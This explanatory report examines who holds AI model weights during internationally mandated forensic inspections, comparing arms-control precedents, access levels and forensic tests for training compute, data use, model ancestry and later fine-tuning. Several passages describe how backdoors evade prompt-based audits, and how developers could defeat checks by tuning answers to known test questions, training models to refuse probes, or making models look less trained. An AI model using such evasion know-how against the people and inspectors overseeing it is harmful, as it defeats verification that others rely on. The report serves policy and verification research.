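# Custody of and access to AI model weights for internationally mandated forensic analysis

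## Why inspectors want the weights and why developers withhold them

Governments that agree to limit how companies train powerful AI models need a way to check that companies comply. One way is forensic analysis, which examines a finished model for evidence of how much computation and what data its developer used to train it, what procedure the developer followed, and which earlier model it came from. Much of that evidence lies in the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Developers guard the weights closely, and their governments have their own reasons to keep them in the country. An inspection agreement therefore must specify who holds the weights while outsiders examine them, and on what terms.

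Suppose that two rival states have promised to declare in advance any training run above a fixed amount of computation. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) analyzes an agreement of this kind between the United States and China. Both sides may keep building, but the declarations are meant to prevent either from surprising the other. A year later, one state suspects that a developer in the other has trained a model above the threshold without declaring the run. The developer denies it, and the suspicious state asks an international body to examine the model.

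The inspecting body could start with other evidence. In Daley's design, a secretariat that the parties govern jointly compares records of chip use with inventories of chips, and asks for closer access only when something looks wrong. But records of an undeclared training run may be missing or false, while the model itself still exists. Anyone with the weights can count them, and that count, together with the amount of training data, largely determines how much computation the run used. How much else an analyst could recover is less certain. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief *Verification of Frontier AI* warned that techniques for understanding a model's inner workings were still too weak to verify them reliably to another party.

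No treaty in force gives an international body the power to make this examination. The closest existing law is the European Union's AI regulation, which lets a regional regulator demand access to models on its own market. Diplomacy has not come close to establishing inspections. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold talks on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). In November their presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of military AI, though neither side has explained how this will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Leaders of 21 other countries and the European Commission have called for mandatory testing of the most capable models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch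 government publishes frontier AI control call*).

### What a copy of the weights is

A large language model is a very long calculation, mostly multiplication and addition, and the weights (or parameters) are the numbers that go into it. Training starts with more or less random weights and adjusts them repeatedly to improve the model's outputs. The trained weights and a comparatively short program that sets the order of the arithmetic make up a working copy of the model.

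A model with one trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. It fits on a single consumer drive, and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer it in about 27 minutes. The training run that produced it may have occupied a large data centre for months.

This makes weights an unusual thing for an inspector to take away, at least by the standards of the two organisations that an AI inspectorate would probably look to first. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons, and its inspectors measure and sample material at nuclear sites. In June 2026 its head said the agency was ready to verify any nuclear agreement between the United States and Iran, according to Yonhap's *IAEA chief highlights verification role in potential US-Iran nuclear deal* (2026). The Organisation for the Prohibition of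 Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the 1993 convention that bans chemical weapons. Its inspectors visit chemical plants that states have declared and can send samples to approved laboratories in other countries.

A copy of a model's weights is the product itself. Anyone who has it and enough chips can run the model, train away its safeguards or build on it without paying for the original training run. The developer cannot really get the weights back, because returning a file does nothing about other copies. By contrast, a swab from the wall of an enrichment plant may hold particles that show how far the operator enriched its uranium, but nobody can build a bomb out of the swab. Some physical samples do carry trade secrets. A chemist with a vial of a new compound can work out what it is, but would still have to manufacture it.

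If a developer has already published a model's weights, the inspecting body can download them, and custody is not a problem because there is no secret to protect. But as of December 2026, the strongest models on the market are closed. Their developers sell access but keep the weights, so customers see only outputs (black-box access). The leading laboratories also have stronger models that they have not released. A limit on large training runs would apply to these models first, and a developer that had broken the limit would be very unlikely to publish weights that proved it.

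### Three inspections or seven

A company may refuse to hand over its model weights because they are its main asset. Its home state, the state whose law governs the developer, might also refuse, even when the company has kept every rule. The best explanation for the state's refusal comes from arms control.

Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that states seldom let inspectors in because inspectors who can see whether a state is complying can usually see other things too, some of which would help an adversary in a war. Inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned missiles, for example, also learn how to attack it. This concern can prevent a deal even when inspections could detect cheating and ending an expensive arms race should leave both sides better off.

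They put the argument into a bargaining model in which one state may arm in secret and the other watches. A deal can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right side is the temptation to cheat, where λ is the chance that a secret attempt succeeds within one period, G is how much better the cheater fares after success than after punishment, and k is the cost of the attempt. The left side is what the cheater stands to lose, where S is the surplus the deal creates compared with its collapse, τ is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded, and δ discounts the future. Inspections raise τ. If that were their only effect, some imperfect level of inspection would always be enough to sustain a deal.

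But inspections can also make a fight easier and more attractive for the side that has learned from them, which reduces S. With invented values of 0.1 for λ, 50 for G, 1 for k and 10 for S, and no discounting, the deal needs a detection chance of one in three. Halving S, with the rest fixed, raises that to 78 per cent. Once S drops below 4, the deal fails even if detection is certain. Coe and Vaynman prove in their online appendix that the inspecting side must also get enough out of the deal not to exploit what it knows, and that what remains for the inspected side must still be worth more than refusing inspections and arming.

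One of their assumptions fits forensic analysis badly. In their model, monitoring sometimes misses cheating but never produces a false alarm, and they note that deals get harder to sustain as false alarms become more common. An estimate of training computation from a finished AI model could be too high or too low, so it could lead to false alarms as well as missed violations.

The test-ban talks of 1963 are the standard example. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union wanted to end nuclear testing, but seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Western governments asked to send inspectors to doubtful sites. Washington had once insisted on 12 to 20 visits a year. Its negotiator then mentioned eight to ten, as Kennedy (1963) explained in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who thought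 the figure had been two to four. By April, Moscow was offering three and the West was asking for seven, according to a joint letter from Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, reproduced in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963). Macmillan had privately suggested settling at around five, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on his correspondence.

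Moscow feared espionage. A 1963 paper for the US arms control agency, which Coe and Vaynman quote, attributed the main Soviet objection to the information about targets that access to territory might provide. Kennedy offered to let the Soviet side impose any reasonable security measures on the journey, provided that the inspectors could confirm they had reached the right place. He also admitted that a suspicious tremor might come from near a sensitive military installation, and said only that some arrangement could surely deal with that.

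It did not persuade Khrushchev. On 15 July he told the American envoy, Averell Harriman, that he would now accept no inspections at all. Harriman's *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* reports that Khrushchev compared the American assurances to a cat's promise to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. When Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room, Khrushchev replied that the cat would eat the bacon as soon as the man turned his head. Ten days later the negotiators agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, which removed the need for inspections, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* recounts. The superpowers continued to test underground routinely.

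Daley points out that three and seven were both political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not technical findings. That seems right, though the number was not the only obstacle. A complaint in the April letter was that Moscow wanted to fix the quota before the procedures, while the West wanted the reverse. An AI agreement that set an annual number of inspections but left the terms of access for later could easily run into the same deadlock.

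The problem is in one respect worse for weights, because the evidence of how a developer trained a model is in the same file as the secret a rival would like to steal. A test site and a missile base are in different places, so an escort can at least try to keep a visitor to one away from the other.

Still, negotiators have sometimes found forms of inspection that both sides could accept. In talks on the 1987 treaty that eliminated land-based intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them on its own soil. According to Coe and Vaynman, the solution that worked was continuous monitoring at a single missile plant, with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones. Both governments signed the treaty even though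 this monitoring would have missed some cheating.

How far this applies to AI is debatable. Coe and Vaynman are concerned with military advantage, whereas a developer also has to consider customers and competitors. Daley regards the comparison as one of method only. Cold War rivals could accept rough parity, but a state that expects a lead in AI to become permanent has little reason to give warning of anything. No inspection arrangement can solve this problem, but one can reduce the drawbacks of granting access for states that already want a deal.

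### Three ways to arrange access

The most direct approach is custody transfer, in which the developer gives the inspecting body its own copy of the weights. Analysts can then work at their own pace on their own machines and retest the weights when better methods become available. Rival states would probably trust the results more than those of an inspection on the developer's premises, but they would also have the most to gain from stealing the weights. Coe and Vaynman see the appeal of a third party that reports only whether a state has complied, but both sides have to believe that it is impartial and that nobody has infiltrated it. The United States reportedly infiltrated the UN commission that inspected Iraq's weapons programmes in the 1990s. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026) argues that countries without leading AI laboratories, such as Australia, make more credible verifiers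 because they have no developers to favour and no use for a rival's methods. It concedes that Beijing would be unlikely to see an American ally as neutral.

In on-site analysis, inspectors examine the weights at the developer's facility. The developer controls the building, its home state controls the border, and both can check what the inspectors take out. This is closest to what nuclear and chemical inspectors already do, and it is easier for a home state to accept. However, the inspectors have limited time and may have to rely on equipment that belongs to the party under suspicion. A rival state has to trust that the developer provided the right model. Other information can also leak even if the weights stay in the building. A 1951 CIA estimate, which Coe and Vaynman cite, warned that inspectors on either side would pick up "collateral" information on matters outside the agreement. An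 AI laboratory has plenty of such information, both on its screens and in what its staff know.

Under the remaining arrangement, inspectors send in a program that runs on the weights remotely or inside a secure enclave (a hardware-protected area of a computer), and they receive only the results, not the weights. Both sides can read the program beforehand. The UN Scientific Advisory Board noted that recent chips already allow some of this, but doubted that the protection would withstand every attack a state could mount. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, would add a jointly verified data centre where such programs could run, so that neither side would have to trust the other's facility. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could do so after five years of serious effort. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026),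 however, say in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing. The UN board also collected expert estimates for verification hardware that rival states could rely on, and these ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

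## Deciding how much access the forensic question needs

An inspecting body has to decide what it wants to find out before it can choose among these arrangements. A customer's access is enough to answer some forensic questions, while others require records that the weights do not contain. For the suspected undeclared run, the body would probably ask how much computation the developer used to train the model, whether the developer used particular data, whether the model descends from another one, and whether the developer has altered it since declaring it.

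### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposed three access levels for outside testers. A May 2026 report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, adopted them (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*).

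AL1 is the black-box access that customers have, plus basic documentation. AL2, or grey-box access, also lets the examiner see numbers such as logits, the scores a model gives to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and perhaps some activations, the intermediate results of the calculation. It may include permission to fine-tune the model by training it further on the examiner's own data. AL3, or white-box access, covers the weights, all activations, the gradients that show how training would adjust each weight, the architecture, the training data and the developer's internal documents.

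Each level combines access to the model with information about how the developer made it. An inspector may need a lot of one and none of the other, so a mandate would do better to list the items it covers than to cite a level.

The argument for going beyond black-box access comes from safety auditing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that auditors can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so what they find depends on the prompts they choose. Prompting had proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off. A developer who knows the test questions can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Auditors with white-box access can use gradients to search for failures directly, study what the model represents internally, and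 fine-tune it to bring out abilities that earlier training had suppressed.

Later experiments have mostly supported this. Charnock and colleagues cite 2025 work in which interfering with a model's internal state uncovered dangerous capabilities that prompting had missed. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, published in 2024, was more favorable to black-box access. It treated such access as the necessary minimum and saw real advantages in it, because the answers show how the system behaves in practice and the developer runs less risk. All of this concerns what a model can do now, whereas a forensic examiner is asking about its past. Prompts are surprisingly useful for some questions about a model's past and nearly useless for others.

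Casper and colleagues also sorted auditing techniques by the access each one needs. Every white-box technique on their list, apart from copying the parameters, works with what they call de facto white-box access, in which the auditor can run any analysis on the weights through an interface but cannot take them away. An inspecting body that needs to analyse the weights therefore does not necessarily need a copy. However, they considered designing such interfaces an open problem, because some seemingly harmless outputs, such as weights multiplied by activations, may let the recipient reconstruct the parameters.

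### How much computation trained the model?

The usual estimate is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only some of their sub-networks. For these, N covers only the parameters active for a given token, as in the estimates that *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, gives for itself and its rivals. The 6 is approximate too. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of training emissions, treats it as a constant that reflects the balance between two kinds of operation in the model.

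For a hypothetical model with one trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, and 30 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 9 × 10²⁴ operations. If the right constant were 7 rather than 6, the total would be 1.05 × 10²⁵. Under a treaty threshold of 10²⁵, the choice of constant would determine whether the developer had broken the rules, even if N and D were known exactly.

An inspector can estimate a model's size without access to its weights. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, did this by testing models' recall of obscure facts. A model cannot work out the founding year of a minor museum by reasoning, so it must have stored the year, and each parameter holds only about two to four bits of factual knowledge. Li assembled 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, kept the 1,311 that passed quality checks, and fitted a line relating scores to size across 93 open models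 with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. That line can be used to convert a closed model's score into a rough size. When Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the rest, the median error was a factor of 1.48, and 86 per cent of estimates were within a factor of three.

This measures the wrong N. In mixture-of-experts models, the scores track total parameters better than active ones, so for the invented model the method would return about one trillion, when the formula requires the active count of 50 billion. Refusals can also make the estimate too low. Li treats the figures for heavily safety-tuned models as lower bounds because those models decline to answer questions they could get right, and a developer who wanted to hide a model's size could train it to refuse more often.

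Someone who can read the weights and the code can count both kinds of parameter. This is technically AL3 access, but the result is just two numbers, and the developer could run the count under supervision without releasing much else.

D is much harder to determine, because the weights don't record how many tokens the model was trained on. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) found that quantising a model, which means rounding its weights to fewer bits to save memory, does more damage to models trained on more tokens. At 12 billion parameters, rounding to three bits did negligible damage up to about 100 billion training tokens and noticeable damage beyond that. Investigators might therefore be able to estimate D by quantising the model and measuring the damage.

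A year later, *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) undercut the idea. It describes a 160-million-parameter model trained on up to 100 billion tokens, with finished versions made at several points by winding down the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. Rounding the weights to four bits harmed these versions about equally, even though they had seen very different amounts of text. In SmolLM3, an open model, extending the context reduced the damage and a later training stage increased it. Averaging several sets of weights can also reduce the damage. A developer could therefore use ordinary engineering methods to make a model look less trained.

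Raw weights sometimes hold a trace of the training schedule. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes a language model using one of a network's running averages to work out how many steps the network had trained for. The average starts at 1 and keeps nine tenths of its old value at each step, so a reading near 0.729, or 0.9³, suggests three steps. After 100 steps, less than 0.003 per cent of the starting value remains. Training a frontier model takes far more steps, and large language models rarely use the type of layer that keeps these averages.

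So an inspector can learn one factor of the product from the weights, but very little about the other. The weights also leave out much of what developers now do after the first stage of training. The *Limite 1B* estimate excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model generates attempts at a task and training rewards the good ones. Generating these attempts uses computation whether or not the weights change much.

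The inspecting body needs training records to reach a usable total. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes one procedure, in which the developer keeps checkpoints (snapshots of the model partway through training). The verifier picks adjacent pairs at random, reruns the training between them with the declared data and settings, and checks that the rerun produces the later checkpoint. A developer might fabricate a consistent-looking record, so the procedure works better if the verifier can also confirm that no large undeclared jobs are running. Researchers have done only limited experiments on the procedure, and it does not fit reinforcement learning well, because one of its defences against cheating requires a random data order.

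*Training Witnesses* (Liu, 2026) reduces the work this kind of checking takes. The trainer records quick fingerprints of the model's behaviour during training, and the verifier only occasionally asks for a replay. Liu tested the method on language models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters, and it added minimal work for the trainer. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes to put the record-keeping in hardware. A secure processor beside each chip would attach a receipt to every intermediate result, and the receipts would add up to the total for the finished weights. But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), proof of training at treaty scale still needs research and development.

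All of these methods depend on records made during the run. A developer that trained a model in secret would have had no reason to make them, and may have deleted any it did make. An agreement could address this by requiring developers to keep records for every model above a certain size and treating any gap as a violation. An inspector who found a model above that size with no records could then report a violation without knowing D.

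### Did the developer use particular data?

Researchers call the standard method membership inference. It relies on models predicting text they have trained on slightly better than similar text they have not. The strong version takes four steps:

1. Train many reference models, some with the text in question and some without it.
2. Record how well each one predicts the text.
3. Measure how well the suspect model predicts it.
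4. Work out which group the suspect's result resembles more.

The inspector needs the text itself and the probabilities the suspect model assigns to its tokens, so AL2 access is the practical minimum.

*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) tests this attack on models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters, with reference models trained on over 20 billion tokens of web text. Its measure of success is AUC, the chance that the test ranks a text from the training set above one from outside it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. In practical settings the attack stayed below 0.7, which is better than chance but a poor basis for an accusation. Repeating it on a frontier model would mean training many reference models of comparable size, which an inspectorate will not do.

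The signal also weakens as developers train larger models on more data and repeat each text less often. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that newer tests therefore pool evidence from many texts to infer whether a whole dataset was used in training. This suits a treaty better, since a government is more likely to ask about a collection of pathogen data than about one web page. The inspector needs comparison text that resembles the suspect collection in subject, style and date, and that the developer certainly did not use. Otherwise the test may detect a difference in style rather than use in training.

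Fine-tuning data is easier to detect. *WARP* (2026) estimates the mixture of datasets used to fine-tune a model by comparing the geometry of the finished weights with the footprints of candidate datasets. Its average error per dataset was about 4.6 percentage points on BERT and 10.4 on GPT-2-Small, roughly a third less than the best competing method, although both models are tiny and old by current standards. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) uses token probabilities to identify the examples that taught a model to reason. It reports good results on those examples and weaker ones on pre-training data, the bulk text of the first training stage.

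White-box access is of limited help in establishing what data a model was pre-trained on. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, a language model that read raw weights often named the right training dataset, but largely by matching the numbers to familiar setups and guessing. Proving that a developer did *not* use a particular text is even harder, because a weak signal may only mean that the text had little effect on the model. Liu's method can answer exact queries about both inclusion and exclusion, but only from records that the trainer made during training. An inspector who wants a firm answer about pre-training data should therefore ask for the data or a tamper-evident record of it.

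### Does the model descend from another one?

A developer can build on an earlier model by starting from its weights, which makes the new model a derivative, or by training a new model on its outputs, which is distillation. Both matter to a limit on computation because a developer could declare a modest training run but not the very large model it built on.

Testing whether one model derives from another takes little access to the suspect model. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a simple test in which the tester sends varied, random prompts to the suspect and the possible parent and counts how often their outputs match. The tester then repeats this with unrelated models to measure how much agreement to expect without derivation, and calculates the probability that the suspect's extra agreement is due to chance. The test has no fixed threshold for the match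 rate because heavy fine-tuning lowers that rate by an unpredictable amount.

*Stemma* (2026) describes a test that needs only ordinary text from the suspect, though it uses the parent's logits to choose the prompts. Li compares wrong answers, since two models that give the same false answer about an obscure fact probably share more than training data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) relies on the fact that language models tend to memorize recent training examples better than early ones. If the suspect's text reflects the random order in which the parent saw its data, coincidence is an unlikely explanation. The tester can also set the false-alarm rate in advance, which would be valuable in a dispute between governments, but the test requires the parent's training order.

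Inspectors therefore need access to the parent model. If it is public, access is not a problem. If it is another company's closed model, or the secret model they are looking for, they need access to two guarded models and possibly the consent of two home states.

White-box access helps mainly against evasion. *Stemma* relies on test prompts and assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect model to detect or filter them. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a comparison that needs no prompts or data. The analyst computes the eigenvalues of each layer's weight matrix, which summarise how the matrix stretches its inputs, and reduces the shape of their distribution to one number per layer. Pre-training largely fixes the resulting profile, and later training barely changes it. The profile is also less sensitive to rearrangements that change the numbers in the file without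 changing what the model does.

Distillation is more difficult to detect, because the student never contained the teacher's weights. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, solved a limited version of the problem by comparing the suspect with an earlier checkpoint from the same family. They collect each candidate teacher's answers to a set of public prompts and score each answer as

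f = −(ℓ_S − ℓ_R)

where ℓ_S measures how surprising the answer is to the suspect, in average negative log-probability per token, and ℓ_R is the same for the earlier checkpoint. If an answer scores 0.8 with the suspect and 1.1 with the checkpoint, f is 0.3. The teacher whose answers have become most familiar between the two versions is the likeliest source.

They tested it by distilling three larger teachers into four small models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, using two sets of prompts. This produced 24 students, and they kept the 19 that had improved. The method identified the right teacher from four candidates for all 19. Without the earlier checkpoint, the suspect's raw probabilities were enough to identify the right teacher for two of the seven students of a Llama model and for none of the other twelve.

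Rawat and colleagues describe this as black-box detection, but it uses logits, so in RUSI's terms it is AL2. It also needs a checkpoint from before the distillation, which only the developer can supply if the model is closed. The experiments covered one teacher at the last stage of training, whereas developers may use several teachers at several stages, and may also use them to rewrite or filter data. The p-values, as small as 10⁻¹²¹, rule out chance but not a shared ancestor, which is a real possibility when so many models have learned from one another's outputs.

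Access to the suspect model's internals can reduce what the inspector has to obtain elsewhere. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) presents a test that uses the student's weights and needs neither the teacher's weights nor the training data. *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) examines which sub-networks a mixture-of-experts model uses for which inputs, a pattern that distillation passes from teacher to student. Li reports accuracy above 94 per cent, even for a variant that approximates the routing from outputs.

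### Has the developer fine-tuned the model since declaring it?

White-box access is clearly best for this question, provided the inspecting body has kept something to compare against. A short digital fingerprint of the declared weights is enough to detect a change to even a single number, assuming the developer has not substituted a different file. If the body has kept the declared weights themselves, an analyst can subtract one version from the other to see where they differ and by how much.

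Black-box comparison can detect some changes to a model but may not identify their cause. The inspector sends the same prompts to the declared version and the current one and tests whether the answers come from the same distribution. Li reports a 2025 study that did this for 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models. With only about ten samples per prompt, it found that 11 of them were serving something different from Meta's reference weights. The cause could have been fine-tuning, rounded weights or some other change in how the service ran the model. Another study that Li cites found text-based tests little better than chance at detecting rounding.

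To find out what data a developer used for fine-tuning, the inspector needs token probabilities and the declared version. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) presents a method that examines the places where the model still predicts the wrong token. If a text was in the fine-tuning data, the right token has usually become more probable even there. The method runs the text once through each model and needs no reference models. The spectral profile can't identify fine-tuning data because it stays stable during fine-tuning, which is also why it is good for tracing ancestry.

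### When the developer may be lying

Most of these experiments used models whose makers were not trying to deceive anyone. This is a serious weakness for treaty purposes, because inspectors who arrive after something looked wrong have to allow for deception from the start.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit deserves, whereas RUSI's levels describe what the examiner may access. AAL-1 is the best current practice, and they recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out material deception by the company. They judge that neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is technically or organisationally feasible yet. They also argue that access should be proportional to the assurance sought, which seems the right rule for an inspecting body too. A provenance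 test through a public interface may justify a demand for more access, but accusing a state of breaking a treaty requires evidence that is reliable even if someone has tried hard to fake it.

The length of access matters as well. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, according to Charnock and colleagues, but outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week. Charnock and colleagues also note that testers on short schedules usually cannot design new methods or rerun failed tests. A forensic team would need to do both if it had to adapt a test from a 2-billion-parameter model to a frontier one.

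### What each level of access exposes

The RUSI report is the most detailed public attempt to match kinds of access with kinds of harm. It draws on three workshops in late 2025 and consultations, involving 39 experts in all, some from AI companies. Google, whose models an inspectorate would surely want to examine, supported the project. The report covers evaluation companies and independent researchers working on closed models, and leaves out government regulators and law enforcement. An international inspectorate, whose staff may come from rival states, is also outside the report's scope, so the report's ratings are only a starting point.

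Hurel and colleagues distinguish seven risks. Model theft means acquiring a working copy, either by taking the weights or by distilling the outputs at scale. Capability reconstruction means learning enough about the developer's methods to build something similar. Model manipulation means altering the model, for instance by planting a backdoor, while a jailbreak or safety bypass gets around its safeguards without changing it. Accidental exposure can happen without an adversary. The other two are credential compromise, in which an outsider steals an examiner's login, and access persistence, in which access outlasts the authorised period. Their matrix also includes weaponisation, the use of a model to cause real-world harm, as a possible outcome.

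A high rating means the access is a primary mechanism for the harm. A medium rating means it makes the harm meaningfully easier, and a low rating means its contribution is indirect or limited. A dash marks a combination rated as not applicable.

| Access | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Jailbreak | Weaponisation | Accidental exposure | Credentials | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
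| Queries and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing internals | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
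| Tools and environment | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and expect them to change. They consider the power to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access. Forensic work mostly doesn't need it, because the tests above only read weights or probabilities. An inspector who did need to fine-tune a model could do so on an isolated copy and then delete it. Even ordinary queries get a medium rating for theft because of distillation, in which someone trains another model on the outputs. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have done this with OpenAI's models.

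More importantly, the matrix rates reading the internals high for theft and medium for reconstruction, while it rates seeing the training data high for reconstruction and gives it no theft rating. Theft is a different loss from reconstruction because the thief gets this model itself, ready to run. The thief also has to move a file that may be terabytes in size, which guards, storage security and limits on outgoing data can make harder. In early 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers without such controls, and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network.

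Know-how is much smaller than a set of weights, so an inspector could carry it out in memory. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) lists what developers want to keep private, including architecture, training methods, datasets and sampling procedures as well as weights. It cites an estimate that algorithmic progress halves the computation needed for a given performance about every eight months. One published improvement, a better way to organise a common calculation, came with a claimed speed-up of 7.6 times. An inspector who saw a similar unpublished technique could explain it to colleagues at home, and a search at the door would not detect it. The colleagues would still have to pay for a training run, but they could use the idea in every later model.

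Know-how can also leak at access levels well below AL3. Charnock and colleagues note that examiners can work out a model's hidden dimensions from the probabilities it returns. They also warn that examiners who visit several companies may unintentionally carry unwritten knowledge from one to the next. Casper and colleagues thought that employees might be the bigger danger, since AI companies regularly recruit from their competitors. That is fair for commercial secrets, but it would hardly reassure a home state worried about an inspector returning to a rival government.

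To estimate the computation used to train a model, inspectors need its parameter count and records such as checkpoints, data and training settings. Counting parameters requires access to the weights, but the count itself reveals almost nothing. The records describe how the developer built the model. An agreement that tried to protect developers by giving inspectors these records instead of the weights would therefore reduce the risk of theft but increase the loss of know-how. It would be better to let a program read the records and report a total, or to divide the work so that no inspector sees the whole training process.

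| Question | Least access that works | What fuller access adds | What the addition exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much computation? | A count of total and active parameters, plus training records; queries alone give only a rough total size | Checkpoints and data allow inspectors to rerun parts of the training | Training methods and data, which inspectors can remember |
| Did the developer use particular data? | Token probabilities (AL2) and the data in question; weak evidence for single texts | Weights can show the fine-tuning mixture; training records can settle inclusion or exclusion | Weights to theft; datasets and the developer's methods for choosing data |
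| Is it a derivative of another model? | Text from the suspect (AL1) and usually logits or training order from the parent | Comparing weights needs no prompts and is harder to evade | Weights of both models to theft |
| Did the developer distil it from another model? | Logits (AL2), candidate teachers' answers and an earlier checkpoint | Internal traces, such as expert routing, reduce reliance on other evidence | Architecture, and weights if inspectors read them directly |
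| Has the developer fine-tuned it since declaring it? | Text from both versions (AL1), which shows a change but not its cause | Comparing weights shows exactly what changed; probabilities help to identify the data | Weights of two versions, and through their differences some fine-tuning methods |

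## Securing the legal right to the weights

An inspecting body needs a legal right to the evidence it seeks. The closest existing right above the national level belongs to the European Commission, the EU's executive. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to require a company that sells a general-purpose AI model in the EU to give access to the model's weights, even if the company and its computers are in California. But the Commission holds this power as the regulator of its own market. An international inspectorate could not exclude a company from a market, and would depend on the consent of the developer's home state.

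### What the Commission can demand

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*) allows the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises AI, to evaluate a general-purpose model. The Office can do so to check whether the developer has complied with the Act, if the documents it has already requested are not enough, or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. In both cases the Commission can demand access through a programming interface or other suitable technical means, including source code. Article 92 itself does not mention weights.

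The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for obtaining access to a model, including its weights. Under Article 2, the Commission issues a decision that specifies the technical means, components, conditions and deadline for access. Access may cover, among other things, the weights, the source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while using it, and every level of access that the developer's employees have. The developer may not impose technical limits that would materially impede the evaluation. The decision can also set a minimum speed, which matters for forensic work because a test that needs millions of token probabilities is impractical over a slow connection.

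The list does not name training records. This is a forensic gap, because establishing how much computation a developer used requires records that the weights do not contain. The Commission could probably obtain checkpoints and training logs through the clause on employee access, or request them as documents under a separate article. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and requires the developer to notify the Commission. The Commission might well want the records to settle a dispute over whether a developer had crossed that threshold. An international body might have to investigate a very similar case, in which a developer is suspected of an undeclared training run.

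The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A developer could therefore argue that a secret model it never sold is outside the Commission's reach, but Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that unreleased models may still fall under the Act. An international agreement would do better to cover any model above a certain size, whether or not it is sold.

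### Access or a copy

Article 2 gives the Commission access to the weights but neither provides for nor prohibits taking a copy away. There are arguments both for reading it to allow copying and for reading it not to.

The narrower reading is that officials may work on the weights where they are stored, but may not take a copy. An examiner uses most of the other items on the list, such as hosting infrastructure and system state, in place. Article 78 of the AI Act also limits the authorities to data strictly necessary for their task, so a developer would respond to a request for a copy by arguing that supervised access is enough.

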